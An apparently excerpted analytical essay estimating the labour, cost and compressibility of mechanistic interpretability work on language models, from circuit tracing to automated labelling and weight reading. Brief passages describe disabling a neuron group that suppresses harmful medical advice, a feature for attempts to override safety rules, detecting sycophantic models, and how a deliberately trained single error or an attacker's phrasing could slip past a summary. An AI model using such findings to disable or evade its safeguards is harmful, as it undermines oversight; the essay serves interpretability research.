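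The model needs the lookup features as an intermediate step because a feature connected directly to the two numbers can't detect "the sum is 5". Such a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from each number. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the inputs for the second pair of problems add up to the same total as the inputs for the first.

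Experiments on Haiku, which adds in much the same way, mostly confirmed this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit and taken the ones digit from 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, when by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

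Addition is about the easiest case, because one can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 problems and see exactly what it does. Even so, when the researchers labelled features from ordinary text examples alone, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a lookup feature for "6 and 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't make such a plot for refusals or sarcasm, so labels there are probably worse.

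Dividing the transcoder's 10 million features by 2,931 gives about 3,400, but this isn't a count of the model's skills, because features for numbers presumably also serve dates, prices and page references. The 2,931 may also be inflated. Lindsey and colleagues note in their joint review that other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders "shatter" that shape into separate lookup entries. A description based on the helix might be far shorter than one that lists every entry.

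### How many prompts would be enough

If circuits recur often, researchers could trace prompts until further prompts stopped revealing new circuits. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that a model contains millions of circuits. Like his guess of a billion concepts, this number isn't based on a calculation. It also depends on where one circuit ends and the next begins, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "circuit" for many different things.

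Measurements of reuse depend heavily on the size of the pieces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for different inputs to the same task in five models. For circuits with 10% of the units, median reuse was 88.6% when the units were whole components and 3.9% when they were neurons. A second scoring method gave similar results. A model has so few components that different inputs can hardly avoid sharing them, which makes the first figure less impressive. Features are closer to neurons in size, so the low figure is more worrying. Still, the few neurons that did recur mattered a lot to the model's performance. In OLMo-2-1B, the only model the study followed through training, reuse peaked early and then declined.

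*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each found for a separate case. Over all 19,900 pairs, the circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same size. It suggests storing typical circuits as starting points for new ones, which would save work, though each new case would still need its own trace. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several such comparisons and advises against assuming either that a circuit will carry over to a new setting or that it won't.

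A single mechanism can explain a model's behavior on many prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 multiple-choice questions that Haiku answered perfectly until researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each, which lowered its accuracy to 48.1%. Accuracy rose to 93% when they suppressed one feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. One mechanism therefore explains about 58 of the 67 wrong answers (own calculation). These questions all had the same format, but mechanisms may also be reused across different kinds of prompts. Kamath and colleagues found that some of the attention heads that help Haiku check whether a banana is yellow also help it check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

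A rough model shows what such numbers would mean for coverage. Assume a million circuits, at the low end of Amodei's guess, and let their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Assume also that every trace is correct and that researchers always recognise a circuit they have met before. The table gives the expected progress (own calculation):

| Uses of a circuit traced | Share of circuits found | Chance that the next use is of a new circuit |
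|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4% | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% | 15% |
| 10 million | 76% | 3% |

Finding 90% of the circuits would take about 18 million uses, or 1.8 million prompts if each prompt reveals ten circuits. If all circuits were equally common, 2.3 million uses would be enough. By comparison, users had generated just over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review, and many were presumably of small models and the same few favourite prompts.

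The weakest of these assumptions may be that the same circuit can be recognised in different graphs. No feature was active on all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts ending in "during", so graphs of what may be one mechanism would look like partly different circuits. Merging graphs from several prompts is still an open problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes using language models to group and label the nodes, which could make a broad search over many graphs possible. Its grouping method so far ignores how the features influence each other, though that is much of what makes two circuits the same.

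Sampling ordinary text also finds the common circuits first. A sample of 1.8 million prompts would almost certainly miss a circuit that operates once in a billion prompts, and if that circuit produces harmful behaviour, it may be the one researchers most want to find. To trace it, they would first have to guess a prompt that activates it.

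## Hours of human work per trace, and what automation saves

Finding 90% of a million circuits would require tracing roughly 1.8 million prompts. At two hours per prompt, that would take 3.6 million hours, or 1,800 person-years (own calculation). Two hours is plausible for a short prompt, but there is little evidence for it. Software can now do much of the work for less than a dollar per prompt.

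### Where the labour figures come from

When Anthropic announced its circuit-tracing work in March 2025, it said understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A Neuronpedia video reportedly put the time at about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* cites Lindsey and colleagues for a figure of one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully.

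These are practitioners' remarks rather than measurements. Nobody appears to have published a study that timed researchers tracing a set of prompts. The remarks probably aren't independent, because few people in 2025 had enough practice to give such a figure. They may also cover different work, since "annotating" a graph doesn't necessarily include testing it.

The researcher spends these hours on fairly repetitive work. They work back from the output, labeling the most influential features based on example passages and the next words those features promote. They then group the features, revise the groups until the graph makes sense, and test them. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in turn and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer. They settled the labels and groups before measuring so that the results couldn't influence those choices.

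People have annotated 15 public graphs for the small model Gemma 2 2B, sorting an average of 34 features per graph into about seven groups. If each graph took one to two hours, annotators spent roughly two to four minutes per grouped feature (own calculation), including time on features they examined but left out. Beginners need longer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to master, and one developer spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand from printed activity values.

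Many traces also fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every trace takes one to three hours, whether or not it succeeds, a useful result takes 4 to 12 hours. Researchers presumably abandon some failures early. If they stopped every failed trace a quarter of the way through, a useful result would take about 2 to 5 hours (own calculations).

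The team chose which prompts to try, so the success rate might be lower for a random sample. The researchers also say that even the successes revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. So two hours of work produces an interesting partial explanation, and nobody knows how long a complete one would take.

### Tracing a long piece of reasoning

An attribution graph explains the choice of one output token. A reasoning text of 5,000 words has about 6,500 tokens, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. Tracing every token at two hours each would take 13,000 hours, or 6.5 person-years, and at the reported success rate only about 1,600 of the graphs would be satisfying (own calculations).

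Some purposes don't require a trace for every token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a piece of reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. At 20 words per sentence, the 5,000-word text has 250 sentences, and one two-hour trace for each would take 500 hours, or a quarter of a person-year (own calculation). That may be enough to check whether the written reasoning matches what the model did, but the account would be incomplete because most tokens would remain untraced.

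Researchers can also reuse labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a tool that groups features by how they respond to test prompts. In tests that changed only one name in the prompt, about 64% of the features carried over. If neighbouring tokens shared as many, and only new features took time, the 13,000 hours would fall to about 4,700 (own calculation). But the overlap was 80–92% in early layers and at most about 50% in late ones. Late features are closest to the output, so the features that carry over least are often those that distinguish one token's explanation from the next.

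Understanding a model's general procedure would save more work. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Someone who knew the general method wouldn't have to trace each sum. So far, finding such a method has usually required studying many related prompts together, so the saving comes only after a lot of tracing.

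Longer prompts, however, raise the estimate. The two-hour figure is for short prompts, but a token near the end of a long text can depend on thousands of earlier ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far back neurons in Llama 3.1 8B depend on the text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Anyone labelling a feature from a later layer may therefore have to read a lot of context. The 13,000-hour estimate could easily be too low for a full account made by hand.

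### Machine-made labels

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method of automatic labelling in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain individual neurons. One language model receives passages on which a neuron is active and writes a label. Another receives only the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The method scores the label by how closely these predictions match the neuron's real activity. Arora and colleagues note that later work, including a 2025 paper by Paulo and colleagues on labelling millions of features, has largely kept this approach.

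Automated labelling is now very cheap. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives GPT-5 mini five example passages for each feature and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The same model then sorts the features into groups. A graph with about 585 features costs around 60 cents, or a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, labelling the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder would cost about $31,000, and labelling a billion features about $1 million. At two minutes per feature, people would need about 17,000 person-years to label a billion features (own calculations).

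The machine-made groups score about as well as human-made ones or better on automated tests. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and tries to pick which five of ten passages activate one of the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for human-made groups and between 81.7% and 84.2% for the pipeline's; guessing would give 50%. In another, the model tries to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to a group. When the pipeline was given the 50 most influential features, which produced groups about as large as the human-made ones, its groups scored 80.8% and the human-made ones 66.6%.

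The second comparison is biased towards the pipeline, because the pipeline groups features by their written descriptions and the test measures whether those descriptions fit together. A person may group two features with different descriptions because they do the same job on that prompt, and the test would score that choice as a mistake.

ADAG compares individual labels written by an expert with those written by a language model. Each described eight groups of neurons in Llama's version of the Texas circuit, and a second model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour. A score of 1 means the predictions correlated perfectly with the actual behaviour.

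| What the label describes | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in the prompt activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which next words the group promotes or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts at each label, while the expert's labels had no such selection, so the comparison favors the model. Still, a practical system could reasonably generate 20 labels and keep the best. Eight groups from one well-studied circuit are also a small sample.

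### From labels to whole traces

Automation now covers grouping and testing as well. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a search for an unknown mechanism can't be scored this way.

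In an open-ended search, the researchers also used the pipeline to annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Doing this by hand would have taken half a person-year to a full one, while the pipeline cost about $50 at five cents per graph (own calculations). GPT-5.4 rated the results. The researchers looked at the ten it rated highest, but not the other 990, and found two interesting ones. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text mentions no water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

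Arora and colleagues went further by analysing many variants of one prompt together. In the prompt, a hurried user has five pills left over, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Their system traced 150 variants, which would take about 300 hours by hand (own calculation), and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. One group of 13 neurons responded to the word "pills". Switching it off raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. This useful finding about a safeguard did not require anyone to read the neurons one by one.

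People still made some of the choices. The system requires the number of groups as an input, which the researchers set by hand to 64 for the capitals task and 20 for the pills task. They also chose which behaviour to explain and gathered the prompts for it.

### How labels go wrong

A label can score well and still mislead. Another group in the pills experiment was labeled "urgent medication reminders", and switching the group off eliminated the harmful answers. Arora and colleagues judged that the group probably serves general instruction-following, because it acts mainly on the final token before the answer. A reader who trusted the label would instead conclude from the result that the group controls medical advice.

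Some labels are more obviously wrong. One feature in a Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture" on Neuronpedia. The probe-prompting tool labeled it Texas-related, and the feature's strongest example was a Texas government document that mentions Austin. The tool also works poorly on unfamiliar material. When its developer gave it a French prompt but kept the English test prompts, it produced no valid groups.

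In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Models have improved since then, and people also make mistakes, as the same team did when labelling addition features from example texts. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. Part of the problem, then, is the evidence that people and models both work from. Five passages may not contain enough information to tell a feature for "6 and 9" from one for "sums ending in 5".

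### Models that answer questions about other models

Some tools might make the list of features unnecessary. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, learn to explain that activity in words without training on human-written explanations. If such tools were accurate, a person could ask about the Dallas prompt and get an answer without seeing a graph. But checking the answer would still require an independent way to find out what the model did.

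A more radical approach gives a language model the raw weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network. Without tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also identified the other three games correctly.

The task was easier than it sounds because the prompt labelled the network's inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and the first layer is laid out like the game's grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, mapped the strongest weights with three lines of code and argued that a person could recognise most of the games from the map. The task also doesn't require a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got three correct answers from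 a model running on a laptop, and each took between 46 and 65 minutes.

Willison's test gives a rough idea of how the work might scale. The laptop model wrote 43,506 tokens of reasoning to identify Pac-Man, or about 2.5 per weight. At that rate, a network with a trillion weights would take 2.5 trillion tokens (own calculation, assuming the networks had the same number of weights). The result was only the game's name and a sentence or two about it, far less than a description of how the network plays.

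Other studies have used somewhat larger networks. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested models on simulated clinical predictors, and *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated some of Takehi and colleagues' experiments with Claude.

| Study | Network | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Computation, not weight access* | clinical risk predictors | 105 to 38,401 |
| Takehi and colleagues | game player | 17,253 |
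| Ahmed | image classifiers | about 125,000 |
| *Same Fix, Different Weights* | middle layers of a model that predicts letters | about 7 million (own calculation from its dimensions) |

For the largest network in the table, Claude could analyse the weights with Python. A trillion-parameter model would be about 140,000 times larger.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the best test of whether a model understands the weights it reads. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, but no tools or class names. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures, and found the weights that separate animals from vehicles. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Claude still found the right split, but it labeled the outputs in the standard order, so every class pair it interpreted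 was wrong. Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights, which left the network useless, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. Claude also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos.

These were mostly single runs, but they point to a clear weakness. Claude did accurate arithmetic on parts of the network but filled in their meaning from memory. It said it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle layers, which would take the most work to describe in a language model.

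Calculation also limits automation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the outputs of one-layer transformers only eight dimensions wide. The language model couldn't learn to chain several calculations in one pass, so the system hands some of them to ordinary code. Ahmed reports up to 99% accuracy with this help. But a computer can already get the same outputs by running the network, so this accuracy measures how well the system reads the weights, not how well it explains them.

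Models do better with tools. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts Takehi and colleagues' experiments by strength of evidence, and one of the most solid results concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. GPT-6 Astra had a Python session and 50 runs of Qwen on practice problems. It traced the loops to a single direction that two layers write to, then removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

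Goedecke objected that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. That is a fair reply to the idea that Astra has a superhuman skill, but it hardly matters for an estimate of labour, because no researcher had to do the work. The fault had an outcome that was easy to score, which a hidden tendency may not have. Astra did worse when it had to tell which of two models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter or agree with users. It failed in all four attempts using the weights alone. It succeeded in all three attempts when it could also see attention patterns on texts of its choice, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

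### Checking and reading

Automation removes most of the hours spent producing a description. Annotating the 6,500 graphs for a 5,000-word text would take 13,000 hours by hand, but a machine could do it for about $325 to $3,900. Annotating the graphs for the 1.8 million prompts by machine would cost $90,000 to $1.1 million (own calculations at 5 to 60 cents per graph). These figures exclude the cost of computing the graphs, and graphs for long texts would be larger and more expensive.

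Checking the average quality of the labels needn't take long either. A random sample of about 10,000 labels is enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within one percentage point, whether the dictionary has a million entries or a billion. At two minutes per label, checking the sample would take 333 hours, or a sixth of a person-year (own calculation). Two minutes is probably too little for features like those for addition, where the checker would have to run experiments.

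Finding the particular labels that are wrong is much harder. If 1% of a billion labels are wrong, the sample doesn't show which 10 million they are. Checking by hand that none of them hides something dangerous would again take 17,000 person-years. Language models can do a first round of checks, and ADAG already switches groups off and measures the effect automatically. But a checker that sees the same kind of example passages as the labeller is likely to miss the same mistakes.

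Automation also creates more to read. The pipeline reduces each graph to seven or eight labelled groups. That would make around 50,000 groups for the 5,000-word text, or about ten per word, and about 14 million for the 1.8 million prompts (own calculations).

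## How far a faithful description can be shortened

Language models can easily produce labels, but few people would read 14 million of them. A usable description of a large model has to be far shorter than the raw output of the tools, and some researchers doubt that anyone can shorten that output enough without losing what makes the model work.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a description short enough for a person to understand could capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights, which hold its capabilities, take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp and work with has to be tiny, perhaps less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could presumably replace the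 model with one that is orders of magnitude more efficient. A summary can cover the main features, but it leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often are.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made an older form of the argument, based on how hard the task is instead of how large the file is. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording describe its rules as heavy-tailed, meaning that any short list of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They expect networks that deal with the whole world to be even harder to compress, because much of what people know follows from no general rule. For example, adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that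 children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. But the code that defines and trains a network fits on a few pages, so they recommend studying how networks learn. They allow that someone may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

Both are strong arguments against a one-paragraph account of everything. But a terabyte is a billion times as long as a kilobyte, and a description could fall anywhere in between. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, and a thousand such books take up less than a gigabyte (own calculations). Engineers maintain aircraft and operating systems with documentation that no single person has read in full.

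A short explanation of a model is also weak evidence that the model itself could be small, because a model must contain every fact it uses, while an explanation can refer to facts the reader knows or can look up. "It recalls the capital of the state" fairly describes one step in the Dallas example, but nobody could build the model from that sentence. The facts about balloons, like the invented birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, limit how far one can compress a model's knowledge, but not its methods for using that knowledge.

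### What to compare the description with

It may be better to judge a description by how much computation it saves than by its size relative to the file of weights. Without any understanding of the model, the only way to be sure of its behaviour on every input is to run it on every input. For a model that uses a trillion parameters on each of ten trillion tokens, the full run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 20 trillion for each weight (own calculation, at two operations per parameter and token). Even a terabyte of explanation would be very short by comparison.

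Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this saving on a toy problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has about 8,300 parameters (own calculation from its dimensions). On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the nearly 17 million possible sequences. To find the largest number, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

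The researchers turned this explanation into proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They tried 102 strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of operations a computer needs to carry it out.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing; it runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
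| Sub-cubic | also the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the longer list of sequences built from them. Checking only the simpler ones makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points (own calculations).

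The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the worst case for everything it leaves out. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with its simplest approximation, the possible errors multiplied. The worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the simple explanation more closely.

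*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanisms. The test is strict, but the transformers tested so far are very small, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case guarantee to one about typical behavior. Hilton's standard, which uses estimates in place of proofs, is a relaxation of this kind.

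I think the change of baseline answers only part of the objection. An explanation can save an enormous amount of work even if it is too long to fit in a paragraph, but its length still matters to anyone who wants to read it. Even the sub-cubic proof takes about 250 operations per model parameter (own calculation), so a proof can be far shorter than brute force and still far longer than the list of weights.

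### Counting the bits in a dictionary

A short description is not necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They argue that the field depends on Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Nobody has proved this conjecture, but researchers can measure how much shorter their descriptions are.

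Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, did this for sparse autoencoders. Imagine sending a layer's activity to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, the message must give its place in the dictionary and its strength. With k active features, a dictionary of F entries and B bits for each strength, the length in bits is at most about

k × (B + log₂ F)

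A public dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, with 65 active on a typical token. Identifying the active entries and giving their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw values at the same precision takes 5,376. This comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because the dictionary captures only 93% of the variance. The recipient also needs the dictionary itself, which has about 19 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the total bits saved equal the dictionary's size after roughly 39,000 tokens (own calculation).

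Using fewer active features shortens the message only up to a point. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one entry is active at a time. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this case (own calculation). Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their conclusion still holds, because 2,006 is more than 1,405 and nobody could store such a dictionary.

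The shortest description should therefore come from a dictionary of intermediate size. The researchers found such a size for autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries learned fragments that meant little, and very large ones learned whole digits from the training set. The shortest description used pen strokes that many digits share.

Minimising description length gives researchers a reason to stop splitting features. Suppose two features are each active a tenth of the time. If they are independent, describing them separately takes 0.94 bits on average, and adding a third feature for when both are active raises this to 0.95. If each feature is active half the time the other is, adding the third feature lowers the average from 0.94 to 0.86 bits (own calculations). Ordinary training favours the third feature in both cases.

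Hierarchies among features can shorten the description further. If a "bird" feature is active only when an "animal" feature is active, the description can leave it out for texts without animals. If a tenth of texts mention animals and a tenth of those mention birds, recording whether the "bird" feature is active takes an average of 0.05 bits per text instead of 0.08 (own calculation).

By the same formula, listing the 235 features active on one token in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about 7,500 bits, or just under a kilobyte (own calculation). This is the length Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind, but the list covers only one token, leaves out the connections, and can't be understood without a dictionary of 30 million entries.

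### Taking the weights apart

A dictionary describes a model's activity but not the weights that produce it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces, so that each input needs only a few. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which aimed to minimise the description length of the pieces a network uses on each input. That version and its immediate successor worked mainly on toy models.

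Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. A second network learns to predict which pieces each token needs. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the model's output unchanged.

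The last condition rules out empty explanations, such as a lookup table with a separate piece invented to reproduce the right output for each training text. It also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of pieces accounts for one text and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should account for both texts. A description of the whole model could then grow by adding pieces, without a new account of every prompt.

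The decomposition has 9,972 live pieces, of which an average of 205 are needed for each token. Labels of ten words each would fill about a book (own calculation). If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the parameters, a trillion-parameter model would have roughly 360 million (own calculation, excluding the small model's vocabulary tables). This figure is hardly more than a guess, because it extrapolates from one small model by a factor of more than 30,000.

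Each piece contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so the full set contains 15 to 38 million, which is comparable to the about 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. A description of the model's computation on a single token is much shorter, because it needs 205 pieces, which together contain 1–3% as many numbers as those matrices (own calculations).

The short version also loses much of the model's ability. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8–12% of its training. The other pieces are also not always safe to ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to leave partly on. On a scale where identical predictions score zero, the difference from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They don't know how robust explanations of single texts must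 be before they add up to an explanation of the model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a method that needs less computation. It replaces each matrix with the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, cutting the number of nonzero weights by about 68%, to 26.8 million. After some retraining, the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, while using less than 1% as much training text. They also replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. This is useful progress in reducing computation, but a description about a third as long as the original is still far from readable.

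### Networks trained to have few connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

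The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This task uses 9 of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a full description of those components would be longer.

A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

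The sparse models that allow these short descriptions need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day, although they had chosen tasks that looked simple. At that rate, a million circuits would take 4,000 person-years (own calculation, with eight-hour days).

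Follow-up work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. The harder problem is whether findings from sparse models carry over to the models people use. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, and trained translators to convert internal activity between them. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model had the expected effect on the ordinary model. These are early results on a four-layer network, and the researchers accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

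### Averaging over a long text

Describing a whole passage at once can shorten the account of a model's activity on a long text. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average a model's activity over each turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each turn then has 128 active features per layer, regardless of its length. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary in June 2026.

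For a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, averaging over turns reduces an attribution graph over four layers from 128,000 possible nodes to about 5,000. The method works on any division of a text, so one could also average over sentences. The graph for a piece of reasoning with 6,500 tokens and 250 sentences would then have 128,000 possible nodes instead of 3.3 million (own calculation).

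Averaging over a turn also reveals properties that no single word shows. When a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, it answered 95. Ordinary features responded to digits and arithmetic, but a turn-averaged feature responded to wrong answers to this kind of puzzle. For a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. The researchers then traced the nonsense by hand to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. Tracing it with ordinary features led to chemical names and a data format.

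The averages lose detail. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the turn-averaged features could pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the best version with ordinary features. Using turn-averaged features to reconstruct the activity on individual tokens gave an error of 180%, worse than guessing zero everywhere. These features can therefore shorten an account of what a long text is about and what broadly led to a reply, but they can't replace an account of how the model chose a particular word. The choice of a particular word often determines whether a calculation or a line of code is right.

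### Frequent circuits and rare ones

A description could also be shorter if a minority of circuits accounted for most of a model's performance, because researchers could explain those and skip the rest. There is some evidence for this in Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model, where a small share of the connections provided 90% of the total benefit to its predictions. But the next 9% required nearly five times as many connections, the kind of long tail that Lillicrap and Kording expected.

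Nobody has measured what share of uses the most common circuits in a large model account for. If a million circuits followed Zipf's law, the most common 20% would account for 89% of all uses, and the most common 1% for 68% (own calculation). The 89% figure follows from the assumed law, so it isn't evidence about real models. Describing only the most common 20% would shorten the list by just a factor of five.

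A description that accounts for nearly all of a model's average performance can miss abilities that took a lot of training to acquire. Bushnaq and colleagues' model had a prediction error of 2.71, and their decomposition of it had an error of 2.72 with all its pieces switched on. The original model had reached 2.72 after 82% of its training, so the last 0.01 of improvement took almost a fifth of the training computation.

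### Summaries and their exceptions

The most promising way to shorten a description is probably to replace many similar entries with one. Suppose a model stores a state for each of 20,000 American towns. Writing out the table takes about 113,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes. For a reader who has an atlas, one line is enough: "a table of towns and their states, as in an atlas". If the model has the wrong state for 1% of the towns, listing those 200 exceptions keeps the description faithful and adds only about 500 bytes (own calculations).

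Lillicrap and Kording doubt that summaries of this kind can shorten a description very much. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. The same is partly true of networks. A model's stored facts about towns are alike enough to summarise by pointing to an atlas, but there may be no equivalent reference for how it detects that a joke is cruel.

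A short description can take as much work to verify as a long one, because finding the 200 towns the model gets wrong means checking all 20,000. If someone had deliberately trained the model to misplace a single town, the one-line summary would still be correct for 99.995% of the towns (own calculation). The summary "refuses requests for help with weapons" could be just as accurate on average and still fail on the one phrasing that an attacker finds.

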